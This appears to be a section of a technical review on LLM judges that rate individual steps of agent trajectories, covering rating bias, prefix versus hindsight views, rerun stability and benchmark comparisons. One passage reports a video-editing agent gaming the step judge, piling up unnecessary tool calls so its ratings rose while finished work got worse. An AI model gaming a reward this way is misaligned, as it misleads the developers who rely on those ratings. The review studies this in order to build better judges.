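Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each of two histories, and in both cases the actions deserve ratings of 0.8 and 0.6. At the second history, the agent has made and repaired an earlier error, which leads the judge to rate both actions 0.3 too low, at 0.5 and 0.3. A cut-off of 0.55 then keeps both actions from the first history and neither from the second, so it discards an action that deserves 0.8 while keeping one that deserves 0.6. The agent also gets no examples of what to do after a repaired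 error. A brief search found no published measurement of this effect.

Comparing steps from different trajectories has the same weakness. If one trajectory has a lenient offset, its weak steps can outrank the good steps of another. One solution is to compare only actions taken in the same situation, though "the same" is hard to define. Feng and colleagues group actions by the state of the environment in which the agent took them. In their ALFWorld training, over 65% of these groups contained more than one action, so most groups allowed a comparison.

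Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, point out that agents in matching states may have made different amounts of progress. In one ALFWorld task, an agent visited the same countertop twice with empty hands, but before one of the visits it had found and moved an object it needed. An action at that visit can look better because of the earlier progress. Their method therefore also matches actions on progress so far. It raised average success by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in four settings with Qwen2.5 models, but in most of these settings the gain was small compared with the variation between training runs. They compared trajectory outcomes rather than judge ratings, but a judge that rates an action higher because of earlier progress would create the same problem.

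### Training an agent with different views

Liu and colleagues tested how the view affects the trained agent, using JEV as what they call a teacher. For each task, the agent made eight attempts, and JEV scored every action in them from 0 to 1. The training signal for action $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A^{\text{out}}_{i,t}+\lambda\,(s_{i,t}-\bar s_u),\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is JEV's score for that action, and $\bar s_u$ is its average score for all the actions in the eight attempts at task $u$. The outcome term $A^{\text{out}}_{i,t}$ comes from GRPO, a standard method that compares the final rewards of a group of attempts. Every token in an action gets that action's signal. JEV's scores for later actions don't count towards an earlier action, so the score term on its own is close to the myopic case.

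An action scored 0.76 in a group that averages 0.50 gains 0.13, and one scored 0.20 loses 0.15. When half the attempts succeed, the outcome term is roughly +1 or −1, so the scores mainly adjust the credit within an attempt. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the outcome term is zero and the whole signal comes from differences between the scores.

Subtracting the average score for a task removes any offset shared by all its actions. Offsets that differ between histories remain, and they cancel only approximately because the updates use clipping. Liu and colleagues didn't divide the scores by their standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal scores causes only small updates.

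They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each combination of view and question. The table shows the share of tasks the trained agents completed, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 72.8% ± 3.6 | 56.8% ± 3.8 |
| With prefix scores, value question | 79.0% ± 3.6 | 67.7% ± 0.5 |
| With prefix scores, progress question | 78.3% ± 0.4 | 66.6% ± 0.2 |
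| With hindsight scores, value question | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.3% ± 1.5 |
| With hindsight scores, progress question | 82.9% ± 2.9 | 71.4% ± 0.7 |

On ALFWorld, showing JEV the rest of the trajectory raised success by 4.6 points with the progress question and lowered it by 9.7 points with the value question. On WebShop, it raised success by 4.8 points with the progress question and 0.6 points with the value question. The added context can therefore help or hurt the trained agent, depending on the question.

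On ALFWorld, the agent trained with value scores in hindsight did only about as well as with outcome reward alone, which fits the finding that these scores hardly distinguish useful actions from useless ones. The WebShop result fits less well, because there the same scores came with a gain of 11.5 points over outcome reward. Perhaps JEV could distinguish a nearly correct purchase from a completely wrong one, or perhaps the baseline isn't comparable.

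Liu and colleagues took that baseline's results from Feng and colleagues, who allowed up to 50 actions per ALFWorld attempt. The agents trained with JEV had at most 30 (both papers used a limit of 15 on WebShop). The shorter limit should make the evaluation harder for JEV's agents, but it also changes their training, so it is unclear which side the comparison favors. The comparisons among the four JEV conditions don't have this problem.

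The standard deviations for the JEV conditions also understate the uncertainty, because they come from evaluating the same trained agent three times rather than training three agents. When Zhang and colleagues trained each of their Qwen2.5 agents three times, success varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 5.0 points. With that much variation, the two prefix conditions are indistinguishable, and the lead of 82.9% over 79.0% could be due to chance. The 13.6-point gap between the two hindsight conditions on ALFWorld is much harder to explain by chance.

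The results by task type may partly explain why hindsight helped. On tasks where the agent had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it, progress scores in hindsight led to 86.8% success, 6.9 to 16.2 points more than the other JEV conditions. JEV itself tended to skip the required step on these tasks. But on tasks that only required placing one or two objects, value scores with the prefix did better, at 95.2% against 90.5% for one object and 73.6% against 65.3% for two. The advantage of hindsight may therefore depend on how often an action's usefulness becomes clear only later. Both environments had short episodes with fairly simple dependencies.

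Good results on these benchmarks didn't require a judge either. Feng and colleagues' method reached 86% to 87% on ALFWorld with the same small model by comparing the outcomes of actions taken in the same state. Zhang and colleagues reached 93.7% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on WebShop with longer training.

The experiment compares views that contain different information, so it can't show how much of the difference in success came from bias in the ratings. It also doesn't test MONA, because the outcome term gives every action credit for the final result, which could correct some of JEV's mistakes.

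## Which presentation choices make step ratings stable?

A judge may rate the same step differently when a developer resends the same prompt, when the layout of the history changes but its content doesn't, or when the provider replaces the judge with a newer version. Each kind of change needs its own test, because a judge that gives nearly the same rating every time it gets an identical prompt may still give a very different one when the layout changes.

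### Stable ratings can be wrong

Averaging several calls is the simplest way to make ratings steadier. Suppose a judge rates a step 0.10 too high on average, and its ratings of that step vary between calls with a standard deviation of 0.10. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an average over $k$ calls is

$$\sqrt{0.10^2+\frac{0.10^2}{k}},$$

which is 0.14 for one call, 0.12 for three and 0.10 for thirty. More calls remove the random part of the error, but they all share the bias.

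*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve models on essay marking. Each model scored up to 2,377 essays, at least three times per essay. One or two calls were enough for reproducible scores, but the models were still less accurate than a second trained human on three of the four sets of English essays.

Agreement statistics also failed to show large differences between judges. On 977 Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, every judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Correlation doesn't reflect this gap because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged.

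New versions of a judge shifted the scores too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and strictness changed in all five, by up to 133 points. The model may not be the only cause, because the software that serves it may also have changed. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the pairs.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 133 points would be 0.13. Even if the shift lowered all step ratings equally, a filter with a fixed cut-off would start rejecting steps it used to keep. The size of the shift may be quite different for agent steps, since these were essays, but the remedy should carry over more easily. A developer could keep a fixed set of steps with human ratings and have each new version of the judge rate them before it replaces the old one. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts,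 and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

The wording of the instructions had a less consistent effect. Sunkavalli had 11 judges score essays again with paraphrased instructions, then compared the judges' order from strictest to most lenient under the two wordings. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Portuguese, meaning about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges changed places, and 0.56 in English, or about 12 pairs. A developer who picks the more lenient of two judges may therefore find that it becomes the stricter one when the instructions are reworded.

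### One step, a window or the whole trajectory

A developer can ask the judge to rate one step, several neighbouring steps, or all steps in each call. The table compares these options for a trajectory of 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each, assuming every call also includes the full history before the rated steps.

| Steps rated per call | Calls | Input tokens | Later steps in view | Ratings produced together |
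|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 820,000 | None | None |
| 10 | 4 | 100,000 | Up to 9 | 10 |
| 40 | 1 | 40,000 | Up to 39 | 40 |

Rating a 40-step trajectory one step at a time takes about 20 times as many input tokens as rating it all at once. Each prompt extends the previous one, so prompt caching reduces the price, but the developer still pays for 40 calls. In return, the judge rates each step without seeing any later steps.

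The last column matters because a language model writes its answer in order. If it rates steps 19 and 20 in the same answer, its rating of step 19 is already in its context when it rates step 20 and may influence that rating. Separate calls prevent this, though the ratings can still share a bias from the model or the history.

Sunkavalli offers indirect evidence from essay scoring. A judge that scores several qualities of an essay in one call may let a general impression affect all the scores. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved this halo effect. Rating each step of a trajectory in a separate call could have a smaller or larger benefit, because steps differ from essay qualities and related steps often deserve similar ratings.

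### Mixed results in CatchBench

The most direct comparison of these procedures again concerns failure localization. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten judges on the 126 short logs from Who&When, using adapted versions of its three procedures. The table shows how often each judge named the decisive step under each procedure.

| Judge | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search |
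|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 38.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| Gemini | 35.7% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.9% | 25.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.6% | 23.0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral Small | 13.5% | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| Nova Micro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

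The seven most accurate judges did best, or tied for best, with the whole log. The three weakest did slightly better step by step, as GPT-4o had in the original Who&When experiment. But most of these differences are too small to interpret. Only three of the 20 comparisons between the whole log and an alternative had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and all three favoured the whole log. Two were the comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, and the third was the comparison with binary search for Qwen3-32B.

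Each judge also answered only once per log and procedure, so the intervals don't include variation between calls. Zhao and colleagues ran two newer judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, several times, and their scores ranged from 45.2% to 50.0% (57 to 63 logs judged correctly). By comparison, GPT-5.5 judged seven more logs correctly with the whole log than with the step-by-step procedure.

The judge could also see more of each step when given the whole log (up to 1,500 characters) than in the step-by-step procedure (1,200) or binary search (900). This may explain part of the whole log's advantage.

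These results suggest that strong judges can handle a short log in one call without an obvious loss of accuracy. They don't show that rating one step per call is less accurate, because false alarms accumulate over a step-by-step search but not when a judge rates a single given step.

### From hundreds of calls to one

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs for a judge of computer-using agents. The benchmark divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. For each step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it.

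The paper speaks of trajectories with hundreds of steps, but those with human labels averaged 55.1 steps, and the longest had 149. The designers went through three main versions of the judge:

- In the original design, each call contained one step and one subgoal. An average task would need about 500 calls just to establish which subgoal each step targeted. All the calls could run at the same time, but none of them contained the history.
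- The next design used one call per step and listed the subgoals that the judge had assigned to all earlier steps. This reduced the number of calls to about 55, but each had to wait for the previous one.
- The final design put all the steps and screenshots into one call and asked for all the labels together.

Wang and colleagues moved to the final design because the judge was largely reusing information from its earlier calls. The change reduced the number of calls and the waiting time, but it limited the choice of judge to the GPT-5.6 models, because requests could reach 500 megabytes and only those models accepted such requests without errors.

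They don't report accuracy for each design, so we can't tell whether the savings made the ratings better or worse. The second design's instructions allowed a step to target only the previous step's subgoal or the subgoal after it. If the judge moved on to subgoal 5 too early, it could not return to subgoal 4 for the following step, so one wrong label could cause several more. The final design kept this rule but at least let the judge see what happened next before it wrote any labels.

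The table shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, matched the human labels in the final design. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

| Question about the step | Second human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

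The judge was nearly as good as a second person at recognising completed subgoals, but far worse at recognising progress. Progress is closer to what a step judge usually has to rate. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective, but subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because the second person did much better on the same questions.

In early tests, the average macro-F1 over the four questions differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs, so the team ran each judge only once for the main results. The benchmark score was stable in those tests, but individual labels may still have changed between runs. The score covers almost 17,000 steps, and changes in opposite directions could cancel out, as they nearly did in Yorke's reruns.

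### Ten turns at a time

A judge for video-editing agents uses an intermediate design. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a small model to edit film trailers, a task that could take more than 60 turns. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the turns in consecutive windows of ten. Its view contained:

- the original task;
- the agent's actions and the tools' output for the current window, without the agent's private reasoning;
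- a selection of earlier turns, with a notice wherever the history was incomplete;
- up to 16 images, of which at most four came from before the window.

The judge gave each turn +1 for demonstrated progress, 0 for routine work or −1 for an error, and could abstain if the evidence was inadequate. It did this three times for each window, in independent calls. The training procedure averaged the valid scores and ignored abstentions, so missing evidence did not count as a neutral rating.

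For each score, the judge had to cite evidence available at or before the turn being rated, and a program checked the dates of the cited records. This prevents the judge from openly justifying a rating with a later event. But the judge has still read the whole window, so it can rate a turn lower because of a later failure and cite an earlier fact as the reason. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't show that the ratings are independent of later turns.

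The windows also give the judge very different context for neighbouring turns. It sees nine later turns when it rates turn 11 but none when it rates turn 10. The training procedure reduces this problem by comparing each score only with scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the same task. Those turns normally have the same position in the window, but their histories may still differ a great deal.

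Even this design didn't make the judge's ratings safe to optimise. When their weight was constant, they kept rising during training while the quality of the finished work fell. The agent made more and more tool calls, and 44.1% of its attempts reached a limit before it finished, compared with 0.3% when it trained on outcomes alone. Its average score was 0.334, compared with 0.413 for outcomes alone. When the developers reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50, the score rose to 0.447. These results come from a single training seed.

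Averaging three judgments could not have prevented this if all three rewarded the same unnecessary checks. The experiment varied the weight of the ratings but not what the judge saw, so it doesn't show which parts of the design helped.

### When people disagree about single turns

Developers usually check whether stable ratings are also correct by comparing them with human labels, which works only if people agree on the labels. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users in suicide and self-harm crises. Three clinicians rated the safety of 492 individual replies on a three-point scale and also said whether each could be sent.

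When clinicians rated individual turns, their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for whether the reply could be sent. The same clinicians reached about 0.64 when they checked the final replies of these conversations against specific criteria. Rein and colleagues withdrew the turn ratings and drew no conclusions from them.

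Kappa can be low even when raters usually give the same answer. If two clinicians each call 95% of replies safe, but their unsafe labels are unrelated, they agree on about 90% of replies and have a kappa of zero. Rein and colleagues don't give the raw agreement for the withdrawn ratings, so the clinicians may have agreed much more often than the kappa suggests. But the labels would still be useless for identifying unsafe turns.

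People can agree about single steps when the question is specific enough. In *OSWorld-Pro*, two people independently labelled progress, which the guidelines defined as an observable advance towards a stated subgoal, and reached a kappa of 0.869. In *DistressBench*, the clinicians agreed most about whether a reply contained identifiable content, such as a crisis service, and less about whether it did something adequately, such as calming the user.

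"Did the agent check eligibility before it paid the refund?" is a better validation question for step ratings than "Was this a good step?" Two people should label a sample independently before anyone calculates the judge's accuracy, and the report should give both their raw agreement and kappa. If the two people don't agree, stable ratings show only that the judge is consistent.

### Which practices have evidence behind them?

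Leaving out earlier scores has the best support, because telling a judge to disregard them did not reliably remove their effect in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments. A developer can delete the scores as long as the judge still sees the outputs of the earlier steps.

The case for a fresh call per step is weaker. Separate calls guarantee a prefix view and keep the judge's own ratings out of its context, but no experiment has compared ratings of the same steps from separate and shared calls. Still, the essay results and the order-dependent shifts among items judged in one conversation justify separate calls where the developer can afford them. Otherwise, a window is a reasonable compromise if the question doesn't require hiding later steps from the judge.

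A fixed layout prevents accidental differences between ratings, such as a varying number of screenshots, but it doesn't ensure that the layout is a good one. On OSReward, changing the screenshots flipped about as many verdicts as resampling alone, but some of Weng and colleagues' equivalent policy rewrites flipped more verdicts than reruns did. A developer should therefore fix the layout and test at least one alternative.

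Always including the original task adds few tokens and shows the judge the user's constraints. The closest experimental support is Chen and colleagues' test of records without the agents' inputs, but they didn't test removing only the original task.

The case for marking omissions also rests mainly on logic, since nobody seems to have tested the same cut with and without a marker. A marker should be more useful when the judge can abstain, as the video-editing judge can, because it can then decline to rate the step instead of guessing.

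Repeating a rating reliably reduces random variation, and it helps most with steps near a cut-off. Three calls are a sensible default only if ratings vary enough between calls to matter. If a judge's main problem is a shared bias, the money would be better spent on human labels. In Sunkavalli's audit, 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to correct most of the correctable error in a judge's strictness, although the judges still disagreed about particular essays.

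Comparing alternative actions from the same history has the strongest mathematical justification, because any offset their ratings share cancels out. The method requires the agent to propose several actions from that point, and it can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong one. If the judge sees the actions together, their order is another layout choice, so the judge should compare them in both orders. Rating each action in a separate call avoids the order problem and still removes the shared offset.

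### Checking two views against identical reruns

A developer might shorten the prompt by replacing repeated test logs with a note that the output was the same as before. Both versions contain the same relevant information, so the judge's ratings should stay the same.

The developer selects 200 steps and has the judge rate each step twice under each view, in separate calls with the same model version and settings. A cut-off then turns each rating into a yes or no. The results in the table are invented. The last column is the average number of flips over the four ways of pairing a call under A with a call under B.

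| Verdicts for a step | Steps | Flips between A reruns | Flips between B reruns | Flips between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in all four calls | 151 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One answer twice under A, the other twice under B | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Calls disagree only under A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Calls disagree only under B | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Calls disagree under both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 16 | 20 | 34 |

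Switching between views A and B flips 34 of 200 verdicts (17%). Identical reruns flip 8% of verdicts under A and 10% under B, for an average baseline of 9%. The change of layout therefore accounts for the remaining 8 percentage points.

This subtraction has an exact meaning. If a step gets a yes with probability $p$ under A and $q$ under B, and the calls are independent, the expected difference between the two flip rates is

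$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{between views}}-\underbrace{\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average of the reruns}}=(p-q)^2.$$

The excess is this squared change averaged over all steps. It would be zero, apart from sampling error, if the layout had no effect on these probabilities. An excess of 0.08 could mean that the new layout completely reversed 8% of the verdicts, or that it moved every step's probability of a yes by about 0.28.

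If the 200 steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 12 percentage points. Steps from the same trajectory usually aren't independent, so the developer should calculate the interval by resampling whole trajectories. *CatchBench* (Zhao et al.) similarly resamples whole tasks, keeping the four agents' attempts at each task together.

If 15 of the 19 consistent reversals went from yes to no, the notes probably make the judge harsher. Both views contain the same relevant information, so one of the two verdicts on each of these steps must be wrong. Two people who haven't seen the ratings can label the steps to find out which view produced more errors.

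A judge that ignored the history would pass this test with no excess flips. The developer therefore also needs steps where the change of view should affect the verdict, such as the invoice import with and without the user's ban on emails. If removing the ban should reverse 60 out of 100 verdicts and only 17 change, the judge makes little use of the instruction, even if its ratings were stable in the first test.
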